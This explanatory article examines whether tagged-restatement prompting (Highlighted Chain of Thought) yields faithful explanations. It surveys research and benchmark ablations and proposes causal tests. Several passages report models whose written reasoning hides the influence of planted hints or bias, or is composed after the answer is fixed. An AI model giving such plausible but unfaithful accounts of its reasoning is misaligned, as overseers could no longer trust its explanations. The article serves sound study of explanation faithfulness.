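# Does asking a model to restate a question with tagged key phrases make its explanations more faithful?

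## What tagged restatement is, and what makes an explanation faithful

Tagged restatement is a way of prompting a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The prompt tells the model to copy out the question with tags around its key phrases, then write an answer that repeats each tag wherever it uses the phrase. Software can turn the tags into coloured highlights, so that a number in the answer appears in the same colour as the matching words in the question. The best-studied version is Highlighted Chain of Thought (HoT), which Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues introduced in *HoT* (2025) and published in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

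The highlights in an answer may not show how the model reached it, although they appear to. A model might tag "144 cans" because it used that number, or because the prompt led it to tag numbers of that sort.

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, then picks one, usually with some randomness. It adds that token to the text and repeats the step. The model therefore bases each new token on what it has already written as well as on the user's question.

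A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), describes it as two draws. Given the input *x*, the model first draws a reasoning text *r* from p(*r* | *x*), then draws the answer *y* from p(*y* | *x*, *r*). Because *y* is conditioned on *r*, the reasoning can influence the answer, but the formula doesn't specify how much. Researchers introduced the technique mainly to get better answers, as Sun notes, and its use as an explanation was a by-product.

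A few-shot example is a worked question and answer included in the prompt for the model to imitate. The examples don't change the model's internal settings; they are part of the text it continues. If eight worked answers in a row have tags around the important numbers, the model is likely to tag the ninth answer too. HoT depends on this tendency. Nguyen and colleagues found it hard to get the tagging they wanted from an instruction alone, especially because different sets of questions call for highlighting different kinds of phrase.

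### The HoT prompt, step by step

The prompt opens with eight few-shot examples, each with a question, the same question with tags (the "reformatted question"), and a tagged answer. The user's question comes next, followed by a short instruction. In it, Nguyen and colleagues tell the model that its explanation should refer back to information in the question, so it should "re-generate the question with proper tags for key phrases" before answering. Key phrases are those most relevant to what the user is asking, and here the prompt repeats the last sentence of the user's question, for instance "how much money are all her jewels worth?" The instruction ends with two empty headings, one for the reformatted question and one for the answer, which the model fills in that order.

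The tags are numbered fact1, fact2 and so on. A phrase tagged fact3 in the answer refers to the phrase tagged fact3 in the copied question. A short script then replaces the tags with colours, so the reader sees colours instead of tags. Nguyen and colleagues also tried other tag names, such as "data" and "important", but kept "fact" because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered most accurately with it. They therefore chose the format for accuracy rather than for how well the tags tracked the model's reasoning.

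One of the eight examples for GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, is about recycling. It belongs to the material that the model imitates, so it shows what Nguyen and colleagues wanted, not what a model did under test. A family gets $0.50 for every 12 cans and $1.50 for every 5 kilograms of newspapers. It has collected 144 cans and 20 kilograms of newspapers. How much money does it receive? The example uses six tags:

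| Tag | Phrase in the copied question | Where the answer reuses it |
|---|---|---|
| fact1 | every 12 cans | as the divisor in 144 / 12, and again in "sets of 12 cans" |
| fact2 | $0.50 | in $0.50 × 12 = $6 |
| fact3 | every 5 kilograms of newspapers | as the divisor in 20 / 5, and again in "sets of 5 kilograms of newspapers" |
| fact4 | $1.50 | in $1.50 × 4 = $6 |
| fact5 | 144 cans | as the 144 in 144 / 12 = 12 |
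| fact6 | 20 kilograms of newspapers | as the 20 in 20 / 5 = 4 |

The answer first divides the 144 cans (fact5) by 12 (fact1) to get 12 sets, which come to $6 at $0.50 per set (fact2). It then divides 20 (fact6) by 5 (fact3) to get 4 sets of newspapers, which come to another $6 at $1.50 per set (fact4). The total is $12.

The number 12 has several meanings in this answer, and the tags help distinguish them. The 12 that means "cans per set" is tagged fact1. The 12 that means "number of sets" is untagged because the answer gets it by division and the question never states the number of sets. The final $12 is also untagged. Nguyen and colleagues treat computed results as new information with nothing in the question to link back to, and they count it as a mistake when a model tags one. The highlights therefore mark the facts that go into the reasoning but don't show why the answer divides where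 it does.

The same prompt ends with a new problem for the model to solve. Henry and three friends share 7 pizzas, each cut into 8 slices, and the model must find how many slices each person gets. The answer is 56 / 4 = 14. The 4 is not in the question, because the model has to add Henry to his three friends, so under the rule for computed results it should be untagged.

### How the examples got their tags

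Tagging eight examples by hand for each of about twenty question sets would take a lot of work, so people tagged a small part and GPT-4o tagged the rest. The people started with 15 questions from several subjects, each with an ordinary chain-of-thought answer. In each question, they tagged any phrase the question couldn't be answered without, and left untagged any detail with no direct bearing on the final answer. Then, in the answer, they gave the matching tag to each phrase that meant the same thing as a tagged phrase or referred to the same entity.

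GPT-4o next wrote ordinary chain-of-thought answers to eight random questions from each set. It then tagged those questions, using the 15 hand-tagged pairs as few-shot examples. Finally, it took each tagged question and its finished answer and inserted tags into the answer.

The tags in the example answers were added after each answer was complete, including its arithmetic. Every example in a HoT prompt therefore contains after-the-fact citations, meaning citations chosen to fit an existing answer. Sun calls this "predict-then-explain", where the explanation *z* comes from p(*z* | *x*, *y*), after the answer *y* is known. A model that follows the prompt works in the opposite order, at least for the copied question. It generates the tagged copy from p(*z* | *x*) and then the answer from p(*y* | *x*, *z*), which Sun calls "explain-then-predict". So the examples alone don't show that the model's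 own tags come after the fact, but the model still learns what a good tag is from answers that were produced without tags.

The rule for choosing phrases also changed slightly between the people's instructions and GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was told to count a phrase as important if swapping it for the closest alternative would change the answer. The two rules usually pick the same words, but they differ on a trick question that Nguyen and colleagues use elsewhere, which asks how many pairs of lions there will be after 13 months if the first pair is "permanently infertile". The people's rule would leave that phrase untagged, because removing it changes the answer but still leaves a question that can be answered. GPT-4o's rule would tag it, because replacing it changes the answer.

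Both rules concern the question and its correct answer, so a person could apply either one without running a model. That is odd for the removal rule, which Nguyen and colleagues credit to a 2016 work by Li, Monroe and Jurafsky on understanding neural networks through erasure. As Sun describes them, erasure methods delete, mask or replace words in a model's input and measure how much the output changes, to estimate how much those words mattered to the model. The people who tagged HoT's examples also considered deletion, but without testing a model. They asked whether the question needed a phrase, which may have a different answer from whether the model relied on it.

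### What the authors claim for it

Nguyen and colleagues say that HoT makes models hallucinate less, meaning they produce fewer statements that are false or at odds with the question. They also report that it raises accuracy over plain chain of thought on most of their tasks, and that people check highlighted answers faster. They hypothesize that the models improve because choosing which facts to tag makes them attend to those facts. They warn that highlights can make a wrong answer look trustworthy, and advise users to inspect answers using the highlights but not to treat the highlights as proof that an answer is right.

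That warning concerns whether the answer is right. Neither the warning nor the experiments address whether the tags accurately show how the model reached its answer. The experiments measure accuracy, consistency between repeated answers, hallucination and readers' behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether altering a tag the model had written, or the phrase inside it, changed the answer.

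Less formal descriptions make stronger claims. On the method's project page, Nguyen and colleagues tell visitors that highlights let them scan a response and "see exactly where it drew its answer from", which is a claim about what the model relied on. The technology news site The Decoder opened its report, *"Highlighted Chain of Thought" prompting boosts LLM accuracy and verifiability*, by describing HoT as a method that helps models "better explain their reasoning". That could also be a claim about what the model relied on, depending on what "better" means.

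### Plausible, supported, faithful

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is true of the model. A statement is supported if the cited text backs it up, whether or not the model relied on that text. An explanation is faithful if it reports what led the model to its answer. A prompt could improve any one of these properties without changing the others.

Suppose a worksheet problem says that a pen costs $2 and asks what Lena pays for 6 of them. The page also includes a stray line from the answer key, "$12". A model with the HoT prompt tags "$2" and "6", writes 2 × 6 = 12, and answers $12. The tags are supported because both values are in the question. The explanation is plausible because the arithmetic is correct and easy to follow. But if the model took the 12 from the stray line and wrote the multiplication to fit, the explanation is unfaithful, even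 though its wording is the same.

An experimenter could test whether the model relied on the tagged phrases by changing the 6 to a 7 and leaving the stray line in place. If it did, the answer should become $14. If the answer stays at $12, the model relied on something else.

HoT's tagging rule picks the wrong phrases in this case if the aim is to learn about the model. The problem can't be solved without the 6 but can be solved without the stray line, so a model that followed the rule perfectly would tag the price and the number of pens and leave out the stray line, which it had used. How often this happens outside invented worksheets is an empirical question. In a new word problem with no hints, what the question needs and what the model uses probably overlap heavily, since it is hard to see how a model would reliably reach the right total without 144 and 12 having some effect on it. The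 two are more likely to differ when the model has another route to the answer, such as a fact memorised in training or a hint in the prompt.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) measures faithfulness by the difference between the concepts an explanation implies were influential and the concepts that truly were. This definition fits tags well, since the implied concepts in a HoT answer would be the tagged phrases. A mismatch can then be a tagged phrase that had no influence or an influential phrase with no tag, and the explanation of Lena's bill has both faults. Matton found comparable faults in ordinary written explanations. On a test of social bias, models' explanations hid the influence of the bias, and on medical questions they were misleading about which evidence had affected the models' decisions.

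This standard seems fairer for the HoT tags in the answer than for those in the copied question. The instruction asks the model to tag relevant phrases in the question, so those tags seem largely to mark relevance and not to be claims about the model. In the answer, a tag sits at the step that uses the fact, inside what the instruction itself calls an explanation. A reader who has heard that the colours show where the answer came from will take these tags that way.

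HoT's highlights are also easy to confuse with existing "highlight explanations", which colour the important words of an input too. As Sun explains, these normally come from a separate technique applied to the model from outside, which gives each input token *i* an importance score *aᵢ*, for example by deleting tokens or calculating how sensitive the output is to each one. These scores are imperfect measurements of the model, whereas HoT's highlights are text that the model writes, like the rest of its answer, so they are closer to the list a model gives when a user asks which words mattered.

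Plausibility is the easiest of the three properties to get from a language model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this to the models' generative power, which often produces responses that are highly plausible but not necessarily faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes it to how developers train the models, and adds that most evaluations of models' self-explanations look at plausibility too. To illustrate the harm, it describes a doctor who accepts a convincing but unfaithful explanation from a decision-support system without checking it, and treats the patient wrongly.

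Work on citations shows the difference between supported and faithful most clearly. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that retrieve documents, answer a question from them and cite them. In its example, someone asks such a system for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document states that the capital is Berlin, and another only praises Berlin's night-life. If the model uses the first document to answer "Berlin" and cites it, the citation supports the answer and is faithful. If the model had the answer from its training and then looked for a document that agreed, it may cite the same document, which still supports the answer, but the citation is not faithful. It may also cite the night-life document because the word "Berlin" occurs there, and that citation is wrong.

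Wallat and colleagues turn this into a definition. A citation is faithful if the cited document is among those retrieved, supports the statement in the answer that it is cited for, and had a causal effect on that statement. Support is therefore necessary but not sufficient. To apply the definition to tagged restatement, one would replace the documents with the phrases of the question.

An explanation may be faithful even if the original text does not support it, though, which is a reason to treat support as a separate property and keep it out of the definition. Nguyen and colleagues list a failure on a passage about 1,003 Korean emigrants, "802 men and 231 women and children". The question was how many more men there were. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B copied the second figure as 201, subtracted it from 802 and answered 601 instead of the expected 571. (The passage does not add up, since the total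 would be 1,003 only if the second figure were 201.) The original text does not support the 201, but the model does seem to have worked from it, since the wrong answer follows from it exactly. The explanation may well be a faithful account of what the model did. The case also shows a weakness in the method, because the links in a HoT answer point to the model's copy of the question, and that copy can be wrong.

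The word "faithful" is itself confusing, because many researchers use it to mean something close to "supported". The 2025 survey distinguishes faithfulness to the input (whether the output reflects what the user supplied) from faithfulness of reasoning (whether the written steps capture the model's internal decision process). It reports that people often confuse the two. Wallat and colleagues found that earlier authors had called an answer faithful when the cited document merely supported it.

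*REFACT* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a recent relative of HoT, combines different meanings of faithfulness. It trains models to restate facts from long documents inside numbered "evidence" tags at the reasoning steps that need them, whereas HoT has the model copy the whole question before it starts reasoning. Training rewards well-formed tags, a correct answer, cited content that occurs among the supporting facts, and cited content from which a second, fixed model can recover the answer without other information. This last condition is a demanding test of the citations, but it shows what the second model can do with the cited facts, and the first model may have reached its answer differently.

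Jin and colleagues also test their models on documents that contradict what the models learned in training, and find them more likely to follow the document. This is relevant to reliance because an answer that follows the document against memory must depend partly on the document. But the result only shows that the document as a whole mattered. To learn whether a particular tagged phrase mattered, someone would have to change that phrase.

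The output alone cannot show whether an explanation is faithful. Wallat and colleagues point out that in the Berlin example, the faithful citation and the one that is right for the wrong reason look identical. They conclude that judging faithfulness also requires information about how the model produced the citation. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. Sun trained models to do better on one measure of chain-of-thought faithfulness and found that the gains did not consistently carry over to other measures. A good score on one test is evidence about the kind of dependence it measures, but may be weak evidence about other kinds.

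## The causal argument: can tags shape the answer they explain?

The best reason to expect the tags to be faithful is that the model writes them before the answer. The tagged copy of the question is therefore part of the input to every step of the answer and can influence it. If someone changed "144 cans" to "145 cans" in the copy, or removed the tag around it, the model would compute the next tokens from different text and might reach a different answer.

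This argument shows only that the tags might shape the answer. The original question is still in the prompt, above the copy, and the model can also draw on it at every step. It could copy the question, add sensible tags, and then work out the answer from the original, ignoring the copy. The tags would then have no effect on the answer, but the response could look exactly the same as if they did.

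So there are two routes from the question to the answer:

- question → tagged copy → answer
- question → answer

A model may use both at once, and the mix may vary from question to question. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues describe evidence that language models often have several internal ways to reach the same result. Asked for the square root of 144, a model might simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 = 144, apply a procedure, and match the problem to similar ones from its training. They cite an experiment in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from the written reasoning and the model still answered 12.

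Barez and colleagues also distinguish between causal and faithful reasoning. Written reasoning is causal if changing or removing its steps would change the answer. It can be causal and still unfaithful, because the model may also have relied on something it never wrote down. Showing that tags influence the answer would therefore not be enough to show that the explanation is faithful.

### Measuring the two routes

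Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, make the two routes measurable. They write *P* for the prompt, *C* for the chain of thought and *A* for the answer. They call reasoning faithful when the information that determines the answer passes from *P* through *C* to *A*, and not directly from *P* to *A*. This requires three properties.

The reasoning must be sufficient, meaning that it determines the answer. The entropy H(*A* | *C*), which measures uncertainty about the answer *A* given the reasoning *C*, must therefore be low. It is zero when only one answer is possible. Jia and colleagues estimate this entropy with a separate reference model, so their estimate shows whether an outside reader could infer the answer from the reasoning, but not whether the original model used that reasoning.

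The reasoning must also be complete, meaning that once *C* is known, the prompt provides almost no further information about the answer (I(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0). If a hint in the prompt changes the answer but not the written reasoning, the prompt contains information about the answer that the reasoning lacks, so the reasoning is incomplete.

Finally, the reasoning must be necessary, meaning that changing *C* changes *A*. Nobody can establish this by reading transcripts, since it takes an intervention.

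Jia and colleagues measure completeness and necessity in two ways. First, they block the model from using either the prompt or the reasoning while it produces the answer, and use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the probabilities of the possible answers shift. A small shift with the prompt blocked suggests that the reasoning is complete, and a large shift with the reasoning blocked suggests that it is necessary. Second, they use gradients, which show how sensitive the answer's probability is to a tiny change in the model's representation of each token. The reasoning appears more faithful when more of that sensitivity falls on the reasoning and less on the prompt.

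To check these measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on hard science questions where adding a hint had changed the model's answer. They used four other models to judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. It did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures, but it scored lower on the blocking measure of necessity. Comparing only two models is weak validation, because a worthless measure would rank them correctly half the time. Jia and colleagues call the measures diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

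Applying the framework to tagged restatement, which they did not study, raises a further difficulty. If *C* includes a full copy of the question, it is complete almost automatically, since the original adds nothing to an accurate copy. It is probably also sufficient, because a capable reference model could solve the problem from the copy alone. Both would hold without any tags. To learn something about the tags, an experimenter would have to count only the tagged phrases as *C* and treat the rest of the copy as part of the prompt.

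One of their experiments carries over more directly. They trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess at the answer, which was right 75% of the time. They then altered the guess either in the prompt or in the model's written reasoning, and compared the resulting shifts in the answer:

(|KL for the reasoning| − |KL for the prompt|) / (|KL for the reasoning| + |KL for the prompt|)

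A positive score means the answer depended more on the reasoning, and a negative score means it depended more on the prompt. The score became more negative during ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. It stayed near or above zero under three of the four training methods that Jia and colleagues designed to weaken the direct route from prompt to answer. Training therefore affects how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning relative to the prompt, so tags that influence the answer in one model could have no effect in another.

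### When the model writes each tag

HoT puts tags in the copied question and in the answer, and the argument from order is stronger for the tags in the question. The model finishes those before it starts to reason, so they could affect the whole answer. A tag in the answer appears together with the claim it marks. When the model writes "144 / 12 = 12 sets" with tags around the first two numbers, the opening tag could influence which number comes next, but the closing tag can influence only what follows. Tags in the last calculation can affect little because the answer is nearly finished.

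The order can also mislead when the model has already reasoned elsewhere. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before the answer shown to the user. Nguyen and colleagues print a HoT response from one of these models, DeepSeek-R1. The question describes a raspberry patch with 40 white animals (half of them rabbits), 36 grasshoppers, 16 wasps and half as many ants as wasps, and asks what percentage of the animals are rabbits. The model works through the problem in more than 2,000 characters of untagged thinking before it writes the tagged question and a tagged answer, which calculates that 20 rabbits out of 100 animals is 20%.

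If the model had already reached 20% in its thinking, it added the tags after reaching the answer, even though they appear before the final answer. The tags might still be accurate, since the model could be listing the facts it had just used. But the argument that tags can shape the answer because they come first would then apply at most to the final answer's wording.

A model with no separate thinking stage may also settle on its answer early. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity at the last token before the chain of thought. On most tasks, the classifiers predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pushing the activity in the direction the classifiers had found often flipped the answer, so the early signal seems to be partly a cause of the answer.

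Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, reports the opposite pattern for step-by-step mathematics, where models fixed the final answer early in under 5% of cases. The two findings may well be compatible, since an answer that takes several calculations is probably harder to settle in advance than one the model can recall or guess. If so, tags have more chance to affect the answer on multi-step problems.

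### Replacing phrases in the question

A direct test would change what the tags point to and check how the model's behaviour changes. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines faithful reasoning by this kind of test, in which an experimenter changes the factors identified as decisive in the reasoning, reruns the model, and checks whether its behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. Tags make the test easier to set up because they already mark the factors.

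The experimenter replaces each phrase of the question in turn with a sensible alternative, tagged or not, and records whether the model's answer changes. Two scores follow:

- Precision is the share of tagged phrases whose replacement changes the answer.
- Recall is the share of answer-changing phrases that the model had tagged.

Precision and recall match two of the conditions that Barez and colleagues set for a faithful explanation. An explanation with low precision cites things with no causal relevance to the conclusion, and one with low recall is incomplete.

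Take an invented problem. Muffins cost $3 each at a bakery that opened in 1998. Omar buys 4 muffins and pays with a $20 note. His friend guesses that he will get $8 back. How much change does he get? A model tags the price, the number of muffins and the note, and answers $8, which is correct. Suppose the replacements then give these results:

| Phrase | Replacement | Tagged? | Correct new answer | Model's new answer |
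|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 each | $4 each | yes | $4 | $8 |
| opened in 1998 | opened in 2005 | no | $8 | $8 |
| 4 muffins | 5 muffins | yes | $5 | $8 |
| $20 note | $50 note | yes | $38 | $38 |
| friend guesses $8 | friend guesses $9 | no | $8 | $9 |

Only one of the three tagged phrases changes the answer, so precision is 1/3. Two phrases in total change the answer, and the model tagged one of them, so recall is 1/2. The original response had the right total and three supported tags, but the model was mostly repeating the friend's guess.

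Models answer with some randomness, so in a real experiment, the experimenter should run each version many times and compare the results with how often the answer changes when nothing has been replaced. Also, if a question gives the same fact twice, replacing one mention may not change the answer even though the model used it.

The larger limitation is that replacing a phrase in the question affects both routes at once. High scores would show that the tags mark the right phrases, but not that the tags affect the answer. Accurate tags may be all a reader wants from the highlights, but they wouldn't support the hypothesis that tagging helps the model use the facts. Testing that hypothesis requires a test of the copy itself.

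### Altering only the restatement

In this test, the model writes its tagged copy of the question, the experimenter changes one number in the copy but not in the original, and the model continues from there. Suppose Omar's problem leaves out the friend's guess, and the copy now has "5 muffins" where the original has 4. An answer of $5 matches the copy, and an answer of $8 matches the original. The model might also point out the mismatch.

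The experimenter should repeat the test with an untagged copy. If the answer follows the altered number equally often, the effect comes from the copying and the tags add nothing. Models sometimes miscopy a number on their own, which creates a rough version of this test. Llama-3.1-70B did so in the question about Korean emigrants, and its answer followed the miscopied number.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest systematic evidence. The researchers had 12 models write an intermediate structure, such as a marking checklist or a trace of a program's variables, before giving a decision. They chose four tasks in which a definite rule determines the correct decision from the structure. They then edited the structure, left the input unchanged, and checked whether the decision changed to match.

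Models' decisions often didn't follow the edited structure. On a fact-checking task, decisions agreed with the model's own structure 72% of the time on average, but agreed both before and after the edit only 49% of the time. For Qwen3-32B predicting a program's output, the figures were 66% and 24%. Models relied less on the structure when they could solve the task directly from the input. They relied on it more in chemistry marking, where the grade is a sum over checklist items and models did badly without adding them up. On that task, the strongest models' agreement fell by only 6 to 13 points after an edit. Somov and colleagues conclude that the structures act as "influential context rather than stable causal mediators".

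Some of the failures may have occurred because the model had difficulty applying the rule, since they largely disappeared when an external tool worked out the decision from the structure. Even so, the pattern is discouraging for tagged restatement, because a copied question contains nothing that the original lacks, so the model can always answer directly from the original. But HoT's few-shot examples teach the model to refer back to the tagged copy, which might make its answer depend more on that copy.

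Somov and colleagues also found that edits disturbed right answers more often than they repaired wrong ones. An experimenter should therefore both put errors into good copies and correct bad ones.

Garcia gave models correct reasoning that ended in a wrong answer line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) followed the wrong line in 63% to 100% of cases, while one with 32 billion did so in about 1%. An edit to the copied question should therefore come before the model has written any result, or the test may only show that the model repeats answers already in the text. A result from a small model also may not hold for a large one. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that edited reasoning may be unlike anything in the model's training data and may produce odd behaviour for that reason. Changing one digit in a copy seems less likely to cause this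 problem, since models make the same slip unprompted.

### Why ordinary arithmetic is a weak test

The replacement test is easiest to run on school word problems, but it is least informative there. In the recycling example, all six tagged phrases affect the correct total. Any model that solves such problems accurately will change its answer when one of those numbers changes. If it also tags the numbers the problem needs, it scores 100% on precision and recall, whether or not the tags influenced its answer. A perfect score therefore shows only that the model can do arithmetic and identify relevant numbers.

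Easy problems also weaken the altered-restatement test. Garcia argues that when a model does about as well from the question alone as it does with written reasoning, an answer that stays the same after edits to the reasoning doesn't show which steps matter. If the model still gives Omar's change as $8 after someone alters the restatement, it was able to use the original question once the two disagreed, but it may still have been using the restatement while they agreed.

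Better test questions separate the information needed to solve the problem from the information the model uses. An irrelevant detail, such as the year the bakery opened, should not affect the answer, so if changing it changes the answer, the model relied on it. A misleading cue, such as the friend's guess, works the same way but is more likely to sway the answer, which is why researchers who study written reasoning often plant hints.

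Questions that twist a familiar puzzle can also separate the phrases a problem needs from the phrases a model uses, because the model may ignore a phrase that the problem needs. Nguyen and colleagues use a question which states that 12 coins are all identical and then asks which one is heavier. A model that has memorised the usual puzzle may start dividing the coins into groups to weigh them. If it tagged "identical" but gave the same answer when that word was replaced, the tag would mark a fact that the question depends on but the model ignored.

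## Benchmark comparisons of tagged and untagged prompts

Nguyen and colleagues compared tagged prompts with untagged ones on thousands of test questions, but they never altered a tag that a model had written. The comparison still has some bearing on faithfulness, because if a tagged prompt reliably scores higher than an otherwise identical untagged one, asking for tags must change how the model arrives at its answers. But the tagged HoT prompt also makes the model copy out the question, write about twice as much text and follow a differently worded instruction, and any of these could raise the score.

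### Accuracy against ordinary chain of thought

Nguyen and colleagues tested five models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash and Gemini-1.5-Pro, and the versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 and 405 billion parameters. Each model did 17 tasks, once with eight ordinary chain-of-thought examples in the prompt and once with the same examples in HoT format. All of the models except GPT-4o also did five harder tasks, some of them with very long questions. The gains, in percentage points, were:

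| Kind of task | Tasks in the average | Models | Average gain from HoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, 2025 version of the paper | 7 | 5 | +1.60 |
| Arithmetic, journal version | 4 | 5 | +2.61 |
| Question answering and reading | 5 | 5 | +2.58 |
| Logic | 5 | 5 | +2.53 |
| Long or hard tasks | 5 | 4 | +2.03 |

The two arithmetic figures come from the same results. The journal's average is larger because it leaves out three tasks on which every model already scored about 94% or more, and HoT added only 0.05, 0.11 and 0.57 points. Focusing on tasks with room for improvement is reasonable, but the larger figure applies only to those tasks.

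The gains are small, but they nearly always go the same way. Across the 105 combinations of a model and a task, HoT scored higher in 88, tied in 12 and scored lower in 5. If the format made no difference, there should be about as many losses as wins. The combinations aren't fully independent, since all the models saw the same eight examples for a given task. Even so, it is very likely that the HoT prompt as a whole helped these models. (It did not help some smaller ones, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama.)

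How much tagging helped is less certain, because some averages depend heavily on one or two models. One task asks whether a typical person would say that one event caused another. GPT-4o gained 15.5 points on it, while the other four models gained 2.5 on average. On AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the two Gemini models gained 14.6 and 9.1 points, while the other three gained 0.4 on average.

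GPQA Diamond, one of the harder tasks, is a set of science questions with four options each, so guessing would score about 25%. The two Llama models scored 21% and 23% on it with ordinary chain of thought, and both scored 25% with HoT. These gains of 4 and 2 points only bring the models up to chance.

Nguyen and colleagues report their largest gain on altered puzzles and maths problems, such as the one about 12 identical coins, where the familiar solution no longer applies. They put the average gain at 11.38 points, but this seems to include an arithmetic error. They give Gemini-1.5-Pro's average under ordinary chain of thought as 40.50%, while its scores on the individual tasks average 50.04%. Correcting this reduces the gain to about 9.0 points, which is still more than three times the gain on any other group of tasks.

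Gains of two or three points can also come from details of the untagged prompt. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) tested 29 models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, and compared chain of thought with two direct-answer prompts. Chain of thought scored 0.9 points higher than a prompt that requested the answer in a box, but 1.3 points lower than one that started the model's reply inside the box. The two direct-answer prompts therefore differed by 2.2 points, which is about as large as HoT's average gain. About a fifth of the outputs from the first prompt had no usable box, and a strict marking program would have counted them as wrong even if they contained the right answer.

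Nguyen and colleagues also compared HoT with four more elaborate techniques, on three tasks and two models. HoT averaged 88.0%, ordinary chain of thought 85.2%, and the four others between 76.0% and 84.7%. Because those four did worse than ordinary chain of thought, perhaps partly because of their prompts, HoT's lead over them is weak evidence in its favor. For example, least-to-most prompting has the model break a problem into smaller questions, and in its worked example for an ordering task, the solution first establishes that the hatchback is among the three newest vehicles and then places it fifth.

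Replications of HoT on models from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. The nearest recent evidence comes from Jin and colleagues, who trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models to restate facts inside evidence tags. They measured F1, the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, on five tasks with long documents. Average F1 rose from 53.0 to 55.3 for the smaller model and from 56.0 to 58.4 for the larger. These gains are close to HoT's, but the training also rewarded correct answers directly, so it isn't clear how much the tags contributed.

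### Repeating the question without tags

Two earlier methods improved accuracy by repeating the question. In *EchoPrompt* (2024), Mekala, Razeghi and Singh had the model repeat the question before answering it. In *Re-reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Xu and colleagues included the question twice and asked the model to read it again, though Nguyen and colleagues describe the gain from re-reading as slight.

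One explanation is that a model typically processes each token using only the tokens before it (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025, *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*). If a list of options comes before the question, the model processes the options without using the question. When the whole prompt appears twice, the model can use the complete first copy to process every token in the second.

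One study tested prompt repetition on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and told them not to reason before answering. Repeating the prompt gave a statistically significant improvement in 47 of 70 tests and a significant loss in none. The effect was strongest on tasks designed to show it. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at naming the 25th person in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%. Adding full stops until the prompt was equally long did not help, so the benefit came from the repeated content rather than the added length.

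A copy the model writes itself should have the same advantage, since the model has read the whole question before writing it. Tagged restatement could therefore improve answers even if the tags have no effect.

However, the advantage may be small when the model also reasons step by step, as it does in HoT. In tests with step-by-step reasoning, Leviathan and colleagues found 5 significant improvements, 1 loss and 22 results with no significant difference. They had expected this, because written reasoning often begins by repeating parts of the question. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) reports no effect from repeating questions in the prompt on three question-answering datasets, and contrasts this with earlier work in which models restated the question in their responses. It may therefore matter whether the user or the model repeats the question.

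### Separating the tags from the copy

The way to find out what the tags add is to compare HoT with a prompt that asks for an untagged copy. Nguyen and colleagues did this in an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. They ran five prompts on six tasks with the two Gemini models and the two large Llama models. All of the prompts except ordinary chain of thought had the model copy the question. Averaging their results over the four models gives the following accuracies (%), with a second column that leaves out AQUA for reasons given below:

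| Prompt | All six tasks | Without AQUA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 81.5 | 81.2 |
| Question repeated, no tags | 83.2 | 83.1 |
| Question repeated, tags in the copy only | 83.2 | 83.5 |
| Question repeated, tags in the answer only | 83.3 | 83.5 |
| Question repeated, tags in both (HoT) | 85.6 | 84.7 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that each component contributes independently to HoT's accuracy. The averages support this for repeating the question, which adds 1.7 points, but not for the two sets of tags. Compared with repeating the question without tags, tagging only the repeated question adds 0.02 points and tagging only the answer adds 0.10. If the two sets contributed independently, using both should add about 0.1 points, but it adds 2.4.

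One possible explanation is that the tags work as pairs. A fact3 tag in the answer refers to something only if the restated question also has a fact3 tag, so tagging only one of them gives the model no links to follow. If so, the links may play a part in the reasoning.

The answer-only prompt doesn't fully isolate the effect of tagging the answer, because Gemini-1.5-Pro and the largest Llama sometimes tagged the copy of the question too, adding two or three tags per question on average. The other two models almost never did. For them, the answer-only prompt and the untagged copy both averaged 82.4%, so tagging only the answer made no difference to the average.

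The AQUA results are a reason to be cautious about HoT's 2.4-point lead over an untagged copy of the question, which falls to 1.6 points without them. Gemini-1.5-Pro scored 83% on AQUA with ordinary chain of thought, 70% after repeating the question, 71% and 72% with one set of tags, and 89.5% with both sets. Gemini-1.5-Flash rose from about 72% to 97% when it repeated the question without tags. It is hard to see why copying out an algebra problem would lower one model's score by 13 points and raise a closely related model's by 24. These swings may have more to do with the format of the answers, such as whether the model ends with the letter of an option or with its value.

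When Gemini-1.5-Flash repeated the question without tags, its score rose by 18 points on causal judgement and fell by 19 on a task about following directions. None of the tagged prompts produced anything similar. The two changes almost cancel out in the average, but they show how far a single result can be from the others.

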